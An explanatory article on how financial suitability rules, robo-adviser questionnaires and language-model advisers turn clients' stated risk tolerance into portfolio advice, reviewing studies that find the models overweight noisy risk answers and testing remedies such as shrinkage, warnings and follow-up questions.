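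In a May 2024 statement, ESMA confirmed that firms using AI in retail investment services remain bound by MiFID II, including the duty to act in clients' best interests, and that their management remains responsible for decisions made with AI. It also warned about biased or poor data, systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, and staff who rely on AI too heavily. The statement did not introduce a new suitability test or a preferred way to measure attitudes to risk.

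The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not list investment advice or portfolio management among its high-risk uses, which carry the strictest requirements for permitted systems. The listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. Profiling people doesn't make a system high-risk unless the system already serves a listed use, so a risk questionnaire that uses an AI model would not normally qualify. People must still be told that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

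### The reform Parliament rejected

The EU's Retail Investment Strategy, a package meant to encourage more people to invest, would revise these tests. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, endorsed the final technical version in June 2026, according to Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy* (2026).

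Parliament rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286 on 12 November 2026, the news agency dpa reported in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*. Approval had been expected to be a formality. Critics said the package would add bureaucracy for advisers without protecting investors better. Some also wanted a ban on commissions, which the negotiators had left out. *Plenary round-up* (2026), from Parliament's research service, EPRS, explains that the first reading is closed and the directive is now with the Council. Dpa noted that negotiators could still change the text.

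The rejected directive would have required suitability assessments to use "proportionate and necessary" information, according to FinTech Global's *EU deal tightens retail investment rules to protect consumers*. That wording could have affected how many questions a firm asked, but it would not have settled whether a rating or a lottery is the better measure. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal would have extended the appropriateness test to cover risk tolerance and the ability to bear losses. Even if Parliament had approved the package, the law firm Linklaters' estimate was that most of the changes would not have applied until around the second quarter of 2029.

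Parliament did pass a separate regulation on key information documents, which describe the risks, costs and possible returns of certain investment products. *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), from Renew Europe, the political group of Parliament's lead negotiator, describes a new "Product at a glance" section with simpler information. This could help Lena understand a fund, but it doesn't change how her adviser must assess her.

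ESMA will consider updating its guidelines in line with the strategy's final outcome, according to The Brussels Times' *EU watchdog targets retail investor barriers, from complex rules to hidden fees*. In a report on barriers to retail investment, respondents told ESMA that suitability and appropriateness tests protect investors but can be burdensome for simple products and digital services. For now, Article 25 and the current guidelines still apply.

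### Britain and the United States

When the UK left the EU, it kept Articles 54 and 55 of the Delegated Regulation in its own law, replacing references to MiFID II with references to the FCA's rulebook. British firms therefore inherited the same duties to check client information and take responsibility for automated advice, but not the EU's later requirement to ask about sustainability preferences. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in November 2026.

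American rules depend more on who gives the advice. Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given an investment profile that includes risk tolerance. Investment advisers, including most robo-advisers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must act with care and loyalty and put the client's interests ahead of their own. This requires a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives.

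The SEC staff's 2017 guidance on robo-advisers treats questionnaires much as ESMA's does. It advises firms to consider whether they ask enough questions, whether the questions are clear, and how they handle inconsistent answers. A 2016 report on digital advice from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, separates a client's willingness to take risk from the capacity to bear it. The report recommends that firms have a way to resolve contradictory answers but leaves the method to them. The two American documents, like the European texts, set no minimum reliability for the questionnaire and don't choose between self-reports and lotteries.

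## How do robo-advisers and language models turn a risk answer into a portfolio?

Software has to turn Lena's answers about risk into the share of her portfolio to hold in stocks. A robo-adviser's scoring table shows how each answer affected the result. To find out what influenced a language-model adviser's recommendation, researchers have to vary the description of the client and compare the recommendations.

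### From questionnaire to model portfolio

A typical robo-adviser gives the client a questionnaire, assigns points to each answer, and adds them up. The total puts the client in a risk class, and each class has a "model portfolio", usually of cheap index funds. The firm designs these portfolios before any client signs up, often by looking for the mix of assets with the highest expected return at a given volatility, so a client's answers only determine which portfolio she gets.

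Suppose an invented firm asks Lena three questions about her willingness to take risk:

| Question | Possible points | Lena's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How willing are you to take risks with money, from 0 to 10? | 0 to 10 | 5 | 5 |
| How large a loss would you accept in one year? | None 0, 10% 3, 20% 6, 30% or more 10 | 20% | 6 |
| What would you do if your portfolio fell by a fifth? | Sell everything 0, sell some 3, wait 6, buy more 10 | Wait | 6 |

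Lena's total is 17 out of 30. The firm holds 30% in stocks for clients with up to 10 points, 60% for those with 11 to 20, and 90% for those with higher scores. It scores capacity for loss separately, and Lena's secure job, emergency savings and twenty-year horizon put her in the top class. The firm uses the lower of the two classes, so she gets €60,000 in stocks.

An answer matters more when the client's total is close to a boundary. Lena could have rated herself anywhere from 0 to 8 and still received the same portfolio. But if she had said she would buy more after a fall, her total would have been 21, and the firm would have put another €30,000 into stocks.

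### Platforms disagree about the same client

Firms choose their own questions, points and boundaries. In spring 2016, Michael Tertilt and Peter Scholz examined 13 leading robo-advisers, seven in Germany and three each in Britain and the United States, to see which answers affected the risk profile and how the profile related to the recommended portfolio. Their study, published in 2018 and summarised in Ross's *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (2019), found that the platforms tended to ask fewer questions than human advisers, and that some asked questions that had no effect on the client's risk assessment. A client can't tell which answers count, so she may think carefully about an answer the program ignores.

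Most of the questionnaires also fell short on Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely the answers to different questions agree. A low alpha can mean that the answers are noisy or that the questions cover different things, as we would expect of a form that asks about both income and feelings. The result therefore doesn't show that clients would have answered differently a month later.

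Better Finance, a European investors' association, tested platforms by posing as two invented clients, a millennial and a baby boomer. Its *Are Robo-Advisors Sufficiently Intelligent to Provide Suitable Advice to Individual Investors?* (2021) covers 18 platforms in Europe, the United States, Australia and Singapore. For the baby boomer, some platforms recommended portfolios they described as low risk, while another recommended one it rated 9 out of 10 for risk. The portfolios' expected annual growth ranged from 1.45% to 7.10% for the baby boomer and from 1.90% to 11.69% for the millennial.

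Only some of that range reflects different views of the client. In some cases, the projected return on a portfolio with 51% in stocks was more than twice that on one with 90%, a gap that must come from the platforms' forecasts. The difference in risk levels is harder to excuse, because every platform was assessing the same person. Better Finance gave only three of the 18 platforms its top score for suitable advice and found very few questions about clients' personal circumstances.

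These results describe the markets of 2016 and 2021, and a platform can change its questionnaire at any time. Standard portfolios can also improve on what clients held before. Loos, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that people who used a robo-adviser took considerably more financial risk, diversified better, invested less heavily in their home country and paid lower fees. Whether the extra risk suited each of them depends on the scoring table.

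### What language models do with a client description

In early comparisons, chatbots looked much like professionals. Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie had bankers at one Swiss bank rate ten client descriptions on a risk scale from 1 to 5, then had ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard rate each description 16 times. According to the University of Zurich's *Study* (2025), the bankers' and chatbots' ratings did not differ significantly in about half the cases, and the differences in the rest had little economic effect. The bankers' scores varied more than the chatbots'. However, the chatbots relied on general rules and often missed details specific to the client.

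Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and concluded that the models could generally give suitable advice. The profiles differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience. These traits say little about capacity for loss, so a model could do well on this test mainly by following the investor's stated risk preference.

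*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) examines whether models use the rest of a client's circumstances. The study created 1,000 synthetic clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, dependants, risk tolerance, investment experience, time horizon, education and marital status. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the full range of each characteristic while keeping the characteristics nearly unrelated. Older people are usually wealthier, so it is hard to tell from real clients whether an adviser is responding to age or to money. In this sample, the correlations between age, income and savings were all below 0.07.

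Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4) then built a portfolio for every client from the same 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo couldn't read the models' rules directly, so they trained a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the recommended allocation from the client's characteristics. If the surrogate predicts well, its workings are a reasonable guide to what drove the advice. They chose between two kinds for each type of asset:

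- A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the clients into groups. A characteristic is important if splitting by it improves the predictions a lot.
- A ridge regression predicts the allocation from a weighted sum of the characteristics, and a characteristic is important if its weight is large.

The researchers scaled the importances to add up to 1, then squared and summed them to get a measure of concentration:

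feature concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here s₁ is the share of the first characteristic, and so on. If ten characteristics each had a share of 10%, the concentration would be 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If one had 55% and the other nine had 5% each, it would be about 0.33. If one characteristic had a share of 100%, it would be 1.

For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, the concentration was 0.78, and the surrogate explained 88% of the variation in the advice. Self-reported risk tolerance accounted for almost all of that concentration, since its share was 88% and 0.88² is about 0.77. Across most of the models, Ross and Lo put the share of predictive weight at 57% to 88%. Their detailed results for stocks include two slightly lower figures:

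| Model | Risk tolerance's share of predictive weight for stocks | The same with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Age and time horizon mattered much less, and income very little, although GPT-5.4 weighted the factors more evenly than the other models. Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse", meaning that a decision that should depend on many factors ends up depending on one or two.

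### Does looking things up help?

In a second round, the models had to search the web for interest rates, market performance and economic conditions before they answered. For GPT-4o, concentration fell by 65% for cash and savings and by 45% for tax-advantaged accounts. Ross and Lo's text gives a 16% rise for stocks, but the shares in the table above imply a fall of about that size, so the plus sign is probably a mistake. For GPT-5.4 Mini, however, risk tolerance became more important for stocks.

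Searching improved diversification for all four models, but it also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients. For GPT-5.4, the average similarity between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. That corresponds to an overlap of roughly 60% of the money, up from 53%. Ross and Lo suggest that the search results steered the models towards the same current products.

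Clients who use a chatbot may not get even this mixed benefit. The model never used search when it was simply available, and used it for 0.7% of clients when the prompt encouraged it. There is also little reason to expect market news to make advice more personal, because interest rates are the same for everyone.

### Is it wrong to follow the risk answer?

A high concentration doesn't prove that the advice is bad. In the Merton rule, risk aversion is the only client trait that affects the stock share, so a program that applied the rule perfectly would have a concentration of 1. The concentration also depends on the sample. Each synthetic client had one of four labels, from "Conservative" to "Aggressive", spread evenly across the sample, and an "Aggressive" label is close to an instruction to buy stocks. If most clients had had a middle label, their risk tolerance would have varied less, and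 the same model's measured concentration would probably have been lower.

Ross and Lo argue that no reasonable rule would depend so heavily on one input, because suitability covers capacity for loss as well as willingness to take risk. They don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone. Their argument is persuasive for clients with limited capacity for loss, a constraint the Merton rule leaves out.

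Newer models seem to use some of this information. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), from Bond University in Australia, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 profiles, five times each. For each profile, the models chose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. Risk tolerance and time horizon affected all three models' choices by far the most, while the client's goal and income had smaller effects. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were also much more cautious with money for a house deposit than with retirement savings, as a sensible adviser would be.

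However, the profiles didn't mention savings or debts, so they couldn't show whether the models would detect that a client couldn't afford a loss. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Leibniz Institute SAFE in Frankfurt, tested leading models on the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, each in the local language, and found that they failed to take a household's balance sheet into account even when the prompt stated it.

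### The choice of model matters too

The SAFE paper found nearly uniform advice across countries, although the models' explanations referred to local conditions. The recommendation depended on which model a household consulted. The Bond University study also found differences between models when they advised individual clients. Each model chose the same portfolio all five times for between 83% and 92% of profiles, but all three made the same choice for only 73%.

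Claude accounted for most of the disagreement. It recommended the 30% portfolio for 28% of profiles, compared with about half for each of the other two models. It chose a riskier portfolio than GPT-5.5 for 253 profiles and a safer one for three. It also recommended more risk for clients saving for a child's education than for those saving for retirement, while the other two recommended much less.

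One of the study's examples is a single man of 45 with moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and 30 years until he needs his retirement savings. GPT-5.5 had an estimated 4% probability of recommending that he hold 90% in stocks, compared with 17% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. The researchers picked this client because he was close to a boundary between two portfolios, so the differences would be smaller for most people. Even so, what his risk answer meant for his portfolio depended on the model he chose, much as the points for an answer depend on the robo-adviser.

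### When clients describe themselves

All these tests supplied tidy profiles with a labelled risk tolerance, but people who open a chatbot write whatever they think is relevant. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write three prompts: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend or save, and one asking how to invest. The researchers kept the 952 sets that passed their checks.

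The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. At each age, they took a prompt from someone similar to the simulated person in age, income and employment status, replaced its figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to the model. A second language model converted the reply into amounts to save and percentages to invest. Market returns, pay rises and job losses then determined the person's finances for the next round.

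The advice was mostly sensible by the standards of economic theory. It would have nearly everyone invest in stocks through diversified funds, with a stock share that declines after age 45. But it relied on round numbers and simple rules, and it let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them.

The model also recommended more stocks in response to prompts written by men than to those written by women. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added a label such as "I am a man". About two thirds of the gap in diversified stock funds remained when both groups' prompts carried the same label, so that part came from differences in what men and women had written. The other third came from the model's response to the label.

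The two thirds should concern an adviser trying to measure attitude to risk as much as the third does. For example, prompts that mentioned economic uncertainty led to more saving and fewer stocks. But a client who mentions a worrying headline may be cautious by temperament or may just be describing the news. A robo-adviser would at least ask both kinds of client the same question.

### Three times as sensitive as a human adviser

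Human advisers are a useful comparison because they also have to weigh a client's stated attitude against everything else they know about the client. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2015 experiment with 424 independent financial advisers and 450 members of the public in Germany. Each participant saw five invented clients, described by 14 characteristics, and decided how much of each client's retirement money to put in risky assets. Nobody earned commission, so the answers reflected what participants believed was right.

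Both groups recommended less risk for clients who were older, more risk averse or new to the stock market, and more for those with higher incomes and more wealth. When participants could tick the characteristics they considered applicable, 69% of the professionals ticked risk tolerance, compared with 75% for age and 71% for income. Factors unrelated to the client also influenced the professionals, and those who took more risk with their own money recommended more to others.

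*From Humans to Algorithms* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, compared a language model with professional and lay advisers. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Person, Different Advice* that the model's advice responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance. Choukhmane and colleagues report that the follow-up also found substantial random variation in the model's recommendations. The Bond University researchers found little such variation, perhaps because their models could choose between only three portfolios, which hides small changes.

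The factor of three doesn't tell us who was right. The model may have reacted too much, the humans too little, or both.

### Why the better measure can still carry too much weight

Lena's rating is a more reliable measure than her lottery choices and a better predictor of investing, but how much weight a model should give it also depends on how accurate it is. By the estimate in the discussion of suitability rules, a single financial rating is typically off by about 1.5 points on the 0 to 10 scale.

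Bakshi and colleagues measured how strongly seven models available in October 2026 respond to that scale. They described each of 100 American households to the models eleven times, changing only the rating. Each extra point raised the recommended stock share by an average of 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model. An error of 1.5 points in the rating would shift the recommended share by about 8 to 12 percentage points, or €8,000 to €12,000 of Lena's savings. Because of this error, the same client can also get different advice on another day.

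In the invented robo-adviser's questionnaire, the same error would leave Lena's portfolio unchanged, because the rating is only one of three questions and she isn't close to a boundary. The error could still shift the portfolio of a client near a boundary by 30 points. Asking several questions helps only if the program combines the answers sensibly.

Some errors in risk answers don't average out across clients because many clients make them at the same time. Ross and Lo point out that investors tend to overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. A model that bases its advice closely on these answers would recommend more stocks to many people after prices rise and fewer after they fall. Since millions of people consult the same few models, their portfolios could shift together.

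Even an accurate rating would leave out capacity for loss. If a man with large debts and an insecure job also rated himself 5, a model that mostly follows the rating would give him almost the same portfolio as Lena. He might not notice the problem. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), users were more satisfied with chatbots with an extroverted persona, even though those chatbots gave worse advice.

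### Human advisers often tailor too little

Clients may do no better with a human adviser. In *Retail Financial Advice: Does One Size Fit All?*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) found that Canadian advisers did respond to their clients' risk tolerance and age. But as Rumpf and colleagues summarise the results, the identity of the adviser explained one and a half times as much of the variation in portfolios as all the clients' characteristics combined. By that standard, a language model that reacts strongly to what the client says is an improvement, since the portfolio at least depends on the client.

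King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose from seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. The human advisers tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients, especially when they recommended riskier portfolios. Most of the AI configurations avoided this, but they recommended safer portfolios than the humans did and responded less to differences in clients' circumstances. Exceptions included newer models that recommended more risk than the humans and a version of GPT-5.2 that closely matched the overall spread of human advice.

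This seems to contradict the finding that a language model was three times as sensitive as human advisers, but both can be true if models respond strongly to a stated risk tolerance and weakly to most other things. The two studies also used different models and clients, and wealthy clients may differ in ways that a single risk label doesn't capture.

The King's researchers estimated that after 20 years, £100,000 would grow to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most conservative AI configuration, with little difference in long-term volatility. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to about £190,300, nearly eliminating the advantage. For clients who can't afford an adviser or would pay a lot for one, a mediocre free recommendation may be worth having.

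But a human adviser may have good reason to give a client's risk answer little weight. An adviser who knew the answer was noisy would rely more on the client's income, debts and plans. The Canadian results suggest that the advisers didn't do this. If they had, the clients' characteristics should have explained more of the variation in portfolios than the choice of adviser did.

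## How much does AI advice change when the same client answers again?

Ross and Lo found that language models base their stock recommendations largely on the client's stated risk tolerance, but many people answer a risk question differently the second time. In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues gave seven language models both answers from real people who had answered the same question twice, and measured how much the recommended stock share changed.

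### One household, two answers

Most of the answers came from the Federal Reserve's *2007-09 Panel Survey of Consumer Finances*, which covers 3,862 American families. Respondents chose the statement closest to the amount of financial risk they were willing to take: none, average risks for average returns, above-average risks for above-average returns, or substantial risks for substantial returns. Two years later, 41% of households chose a different statement, and the correlation between the first and second answers was 0.47.

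Bakshi and colleagues sampled 800 households with at least $5,000 in financial assets. They told each model to act as a financial adviser and gave it the client's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and one of the household's two answers about risk. One client, for example, was a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, an income of $43,000 and financial assets of $37,000, who was willing to take average risks. The model replied only with the share to hold in stocks. In a separate request, the researchers gave it the same facts with the household's other answer about risk.

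Because the facts stayed the same, only the new answer or the model's randomness could change the advice. To measure the randomness, the researchers also sent the same prompts twice. Two of the models came from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol). The other three were Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Comparison | Average change in stock share, lowest to highest model |
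|---|---|
| Same prompt twice | 0.6 to 4.2 points |
| First and second risk answer, all households | 10 to 16 points |
| First and second risk answer, only households that changed their answer | 24 to 35 points |

The middle row shows the swing, the average change in recommended stock share when only the risk answer changes. This average includes the many households that gave the same answer twice. For a client with €100,000 who did change her answer, the recommended amount in stocks would typically differ by €24,000 to €35,000.

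Bakshi and colleagues also divided the swing by the spread, which is how much the advice differed between clients. They did this because a model could eliminate the swing by recommending 50% in stocks to everyone, which would be useless. The ratio was between 0.43 and 0.52, so answering again changed the advice a client received by about half as much as advice varied between clients.

The two interviews took place before and after the 2008 financial crisis, and some people had surely become more cautious. As a check, the researchers used ratings that 171 people in Frey and colleagues' laboratory study gave six months apart, with no crisis in between. About a third of these people moved by at least two points on the 0 to 10 scale. Their profiles contained little except the rating, and the AI's advice changed by 11 to 18 points.

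### Why advice is least stable for clients under 40

The swing was 20.4 points for clients under 40, 13.6 for those aged 40 to 59, and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Half of the households under 40 in the test changed their answers, compared with 31% of the oldest group. When clients changed their answers, the models moved their advice by an average of 38 points for those under 40 and 29 points for the oldest group.

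The second difference comes from how the models treat age. In the test with eleven versions of each household, each extra rating point added 8.4 percentage points of stocks for clients under 40 but only 5.2 for those 60 and over. The models limit stocks for older clients, however willing those clients are to take risk. At a rating of 10, they recommended 85% in stocks to the youngest group and 55% to the oldest, so advice to older clients can vary less with the rating.

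The larger swing among the under-40s comes more from how often they change their answers than from how strongly the advice responds to each change. If they had changed their answers only as often as the oldest group, their swing would have been about 14 points, which closes most of the gap between the two groups. A long horizon can justify holding more stocks at 30 than at 65, but it doesn't justify moving a 30-year-old's savings further in response to an answer that changed by chance.

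Poorer households also received less stable advice, with a swing of 17.1 points in the bottom third by net worth and 11.2 in the top third. Much of this gap reflects age, since the median age was 40 in the bottom third and 55 in the top. Once Bakshi and colleagues controlled for age, income and education, they could no longer distinguish the effect of wealth from zero. The swing still fell by 2.5 points with each additional decade of age.

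### How much of an answer to believe

If an answer is partly noise, an adviser should let it move the estimate of the client's attitude by less than its full amount. This is shrinkage. The simplest version is Truman Kelley's formula, which Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, examines:

estimated attitude = average + reliability × (answer − average)

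With a reliability of 1, the estimate is the answer itself. With a reliability of 0, everyone gets the average.

An adviser usually knows more about a client than the average, so Bakshi and colleagues replace the average with the answer they would expect from someone of the client's age, income, wealth and education:

estimated attitude = expected answer + λ × (answer − expected answer)

λ = (reliability − share explained by facts) / (1 − share explained by facts)

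To derive λ, we first set the total variance of people's answers to 1. A reliability of 0.47 means that true differences in attitude account for 0.47 of this variance and noise for 0.53. The facts explain 0.21 of the variance, and since they can't predict random noise, all of that 0.21 must be part of the 0.47 due to attitude.

The facts about a client explain 0.21 of the variance in answers, which leaves 0.79. Attitudes account for 0.47 of the variance, and subtracting the same 0.21 leaves 0.26. About a third of the remaining variance (0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33) therefore reflects real differences in attitude. When a client's answer differs from what her circumstances suggest, the adviser should treat about a third of the difference as real. This fraction is lower than the reliability of 0.47 because the facts have already accounted for the most predictable part of her attitude.

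Suppose Lena answers the American question by picking above-average risks, which is level 3 on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). Her circumstances suggest 2.2, so her estimated attitude is 2.2 + 0.33 × (3 − 2.2), or 2.46. Two years later she picks average risks, level 2, and the estimate becomes 2.2 + 0.33 × (2 − 2.2), or 2.13. Her answer has fallen by one level, but the estimate has fallen by only a third of a level. In a later test by Bakshi and colleagues, the models moved their advice by an average of 33.5 points for a one-level change. At that rate, advice based on Lena's raw answers would shift €33,500 of her €100,000, while advice based on the shrunken estimates would shift about €11,000.

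Shrinkage also makes the estimates more accurate on average. With these figures, a raw answer is typically off by 0.73 standard deviations. Kelley's formula reduces the error to 0.50, and using the client's facts reduces it to 0.42.

Shrinking scores also has drawbacks. Brennan points out that shrunken scores are biased, since they tend to be too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high ones. A person's estimate also depends on which of her groups the firm uses. If the firm added gender to the facts it uses, Lena's estimate would probably fall, because women on average rate themselves as less willing to take risks. A man with the same answer, job and savings would then get more stocks, which the firm might find hard to defend to either of them.

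### Do the models overreact?

Nobody knows the right stock share for any of the 800 households, so Bakshi and colleagues compared each model with a benchmark based on its own advice. They fitted a simple linear rule to the model's advice, replaced the raw answer in the rule with the shrunken estimate, and calculated how much the advice would then change. With λ at 0.33, the rule's advice changes a third as much, so the change in the model's actual advice must be about three times as large as the benchmark.

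That comparison would be unfair to a model that already discounts the answer, so the researchers asked again about the first 200 households, adding a note that answers to this question are very reliable. A model that had been discounting properly should have responded about three times as strongly with the note. Five models hardly changed. Claude Haiku 5.5's normal response was 89% of its response with the note, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77%, so these two may discount a little. With the response to the note as the baseline, the swings were 2.4 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) to 3.3 (Mistral Large 4) times as large as the reliability of the answers would justify.

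These factors rest on five assumptions:

- The answer is the client's attitude plus noise that is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the client's age, income and other facts.
- The model's advice is a linear function of the answer and the facts.
- The retest correlation measures the answer's reliability.
- A model that has been told the answer is very reliable responds to it without any discount.

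The first assumption can't be exactly true with four statements, because a person at the most cautious level can only err towards more risk. Treating the statements as coarse categories on a continuous scale lowered the factors to between 2.0 and 2.7. Nobody can verify the last assumption from a model's replies. The factors are too high if the model kept discounting the answer despite the note, and too low if it treated the note as a request to give the answer more weight.

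The fourth matters most. A retest correlation across the 2008 crisis treats every real change of attitude as noise, so it probably understates the reliability of the answer. The laboratory ratings had a six-month correlation of 0.57, and self-reports in the same study averaged 0.68. The overreaction shrinks quickly as the assumed reliability rises:

| Assumed reliability | λ | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Other six models |
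|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.4 times | 3.0 to 3.3 times |
| 0.57 | 0.46 | 1.8 times | 2.2 to 2.4 times |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4 times | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 times | 1.3 to 1.5 times |

At a reliability of 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice is statistically compatible with no overreaction, though Bakshi and colleagues know of no single question that reliable. *The Grable and Lytton risk-tolerance scale* (Kuzniak, Rabbani and colleagues, 2015) cites a separate estimate of 0.52 to 0.59 for this question. That would put λ between 0.39 and 0.48, and most models would overreact by a factor of roughly two to two and a half, which seems a better guess than three.

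The researchers observed the swing in recommendations directly, so it does not depend on these assumptions. But they did not measure harm, such as losses or breaches of suitability rules. They also did not have a human adviser assess the same client twice, so the study does not show that human advice would have been steadier.

### Warning the model that the answer is noisy

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model about the problem. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that answers to the question are not very reliable and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later. These are the results for the first 200 households:

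| Model | Swing without the warning | Swing with the warning | Change in average stock share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11.2 | 5.2 | +6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14.3 | 8.0 | +3.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.6 | 14.2 | −1.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.9 | 12.4 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.4 | 12.4 | +3.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 16.9 | 9.7 | +8.8 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 18.1 | 9.4 | +7.7 |

With the warning, Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing is close to the 4.6 points that shrinkage would produce. The warning hardly affected GPT-6.1 Sol, so a firm can't assume that one that works on one model will work on another.

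The last column shows a side effect of the warning, which moved the models' advice for everyone towards a generic middle portfolio. The models advised clients who had said they would take no financial risk to hold 4% in stocks without the warning and 22% with it, while the recommended stock share for clients at the two boldest levels fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. Because cautious answers are common, the average stock share rose. With the warning, the models also gave more weight to age, but hardly any more to the client's financial assets.

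An EU firm would struggle to explain a 22% stock share in the written statement it owes a client who has refused all risk. But proper shrinkage could produce a similar result. If a client chooses level 1 and her circumstances suggest 1.6, her estimated attitude is 1.4. At 33.5 percentage points per level, her stock share would rise from 4% to about 17%. One answer isn't enough to tell whether this corrects a slip or overrides a refusal she meant.

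A firm that still wants to discount answers would do better to calculate the shrunken score in its own software and pass that to the model. The firm can then check the size of the discount and explain it to the client, which it can't do when the discount depends on how the model interprets "not very reliable".

### Asking more questions

A more reliable measurement needs less discounting. By the Spearman–Brown formula, three questions with a reliability of 0.47 each would have a combined reliability of 0.73. Averaging the answers also removes noise unrelated to the facts, which raises the share of variation the facts explain from 0.21 to about 0.32. λ then becomes (0.73 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.60, so the adviser can give the client's answers nearly twice as much weight.

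For a returning client, the firm can get part of this gain by averaging her old and new answers. Averaging two answers would reach 0.64, but an average reacts slowly when a client really has changed her mind.

The formula assumes that all the questions measure the same thing, an assumption that matters most for short tests. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (Ellis, 2023) shows that the formula also works for long tests of mixed questions if the test maker draws the questions at random from a large pool, but that it can overestimate the reliability of short tests.

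The scale that Kuzniak and colleagues studied has 13 questions on investment risk, comfort and experience with risk, and speculation. If each were as reliable as the single American question, the formula would predict a reliability of 0.92. Among 160,279 people who took the test online, Cronbach's alpha was only 0.77. That is still a clear improvement on one question, and it seems to carry over to repeated testing. In *A Comparison of Financial Risk-Tolerance Assessment Methods in Predicting Subsequent Risk Tolerance* (2024), 365 people took the scale, the single question and a set of hypothetical gambles on their income twice, six months apart. The scale was the most stable of the three and the gambles the least.

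*Estimating risky behavior with multiple-item risk measures* (Sakha and Menkhoff) compared seven measures in 760 people and found that combinations explained risky behaviour considerably better than single items, especially when they mixed different methods.

Bakshi and colleagues had less success when they also gave the models the laboratory participants' answers to three questions about how likely they would be to put part of their income into a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but the advice also differed less from person to person, so the ratio of swing to spread did not clearly improve for six of the seven models. The average share allocated to stocks fell by 5.8 to 12.1 points. The three questions did not measure a single attitude, since someone can be keen on both growth funds and government bonds, and the models had to work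 out how to combine the answers. The result is weak evidence of how a tested scale, scored by the firm, would perform.

### Asking the client why the answer changed

A warning and a longer questionnaire are the same for every client, so if they make the advice less sensitive to someone picking the wrong statement, they also make it less sensitive to a real change in attitude. A good human adviser would notice that the client's two answers differ and ask about it.

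Bakshi and colleagues tested this with the same 200 households. The models saw the client's previous answer and a new one that was one level higher or lower. In one version, the adviser asked which statement described the client's current willingness to take risk, and whether any difference from last time was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In scripted replies, some clients said they had misunderstood and the old answer still held, and others said they had reconsidered and meant the new one. The table compares each client's advice with what the model recommended when the answer had stayed the same.

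| How the model was used | Change in stock share when the new answer was a mistake | Change when the client meant it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Advice with the warning about noise | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| Advice after one question | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

Without the question, the models could not tell clients who had changed their answers by mistake from those who had done so deliberately, and the warning roughly halved the response to both. With the question, the advice barely changed after a mistake, and after a deliberate change it moved slightly more than before. This held for all seven models and in every age group. Among clients under 40, the unwanted change fell from 41.9 points to 2.5. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well as a conversation, so the steadier advice came from the information in the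 reply rather than the conversation format.

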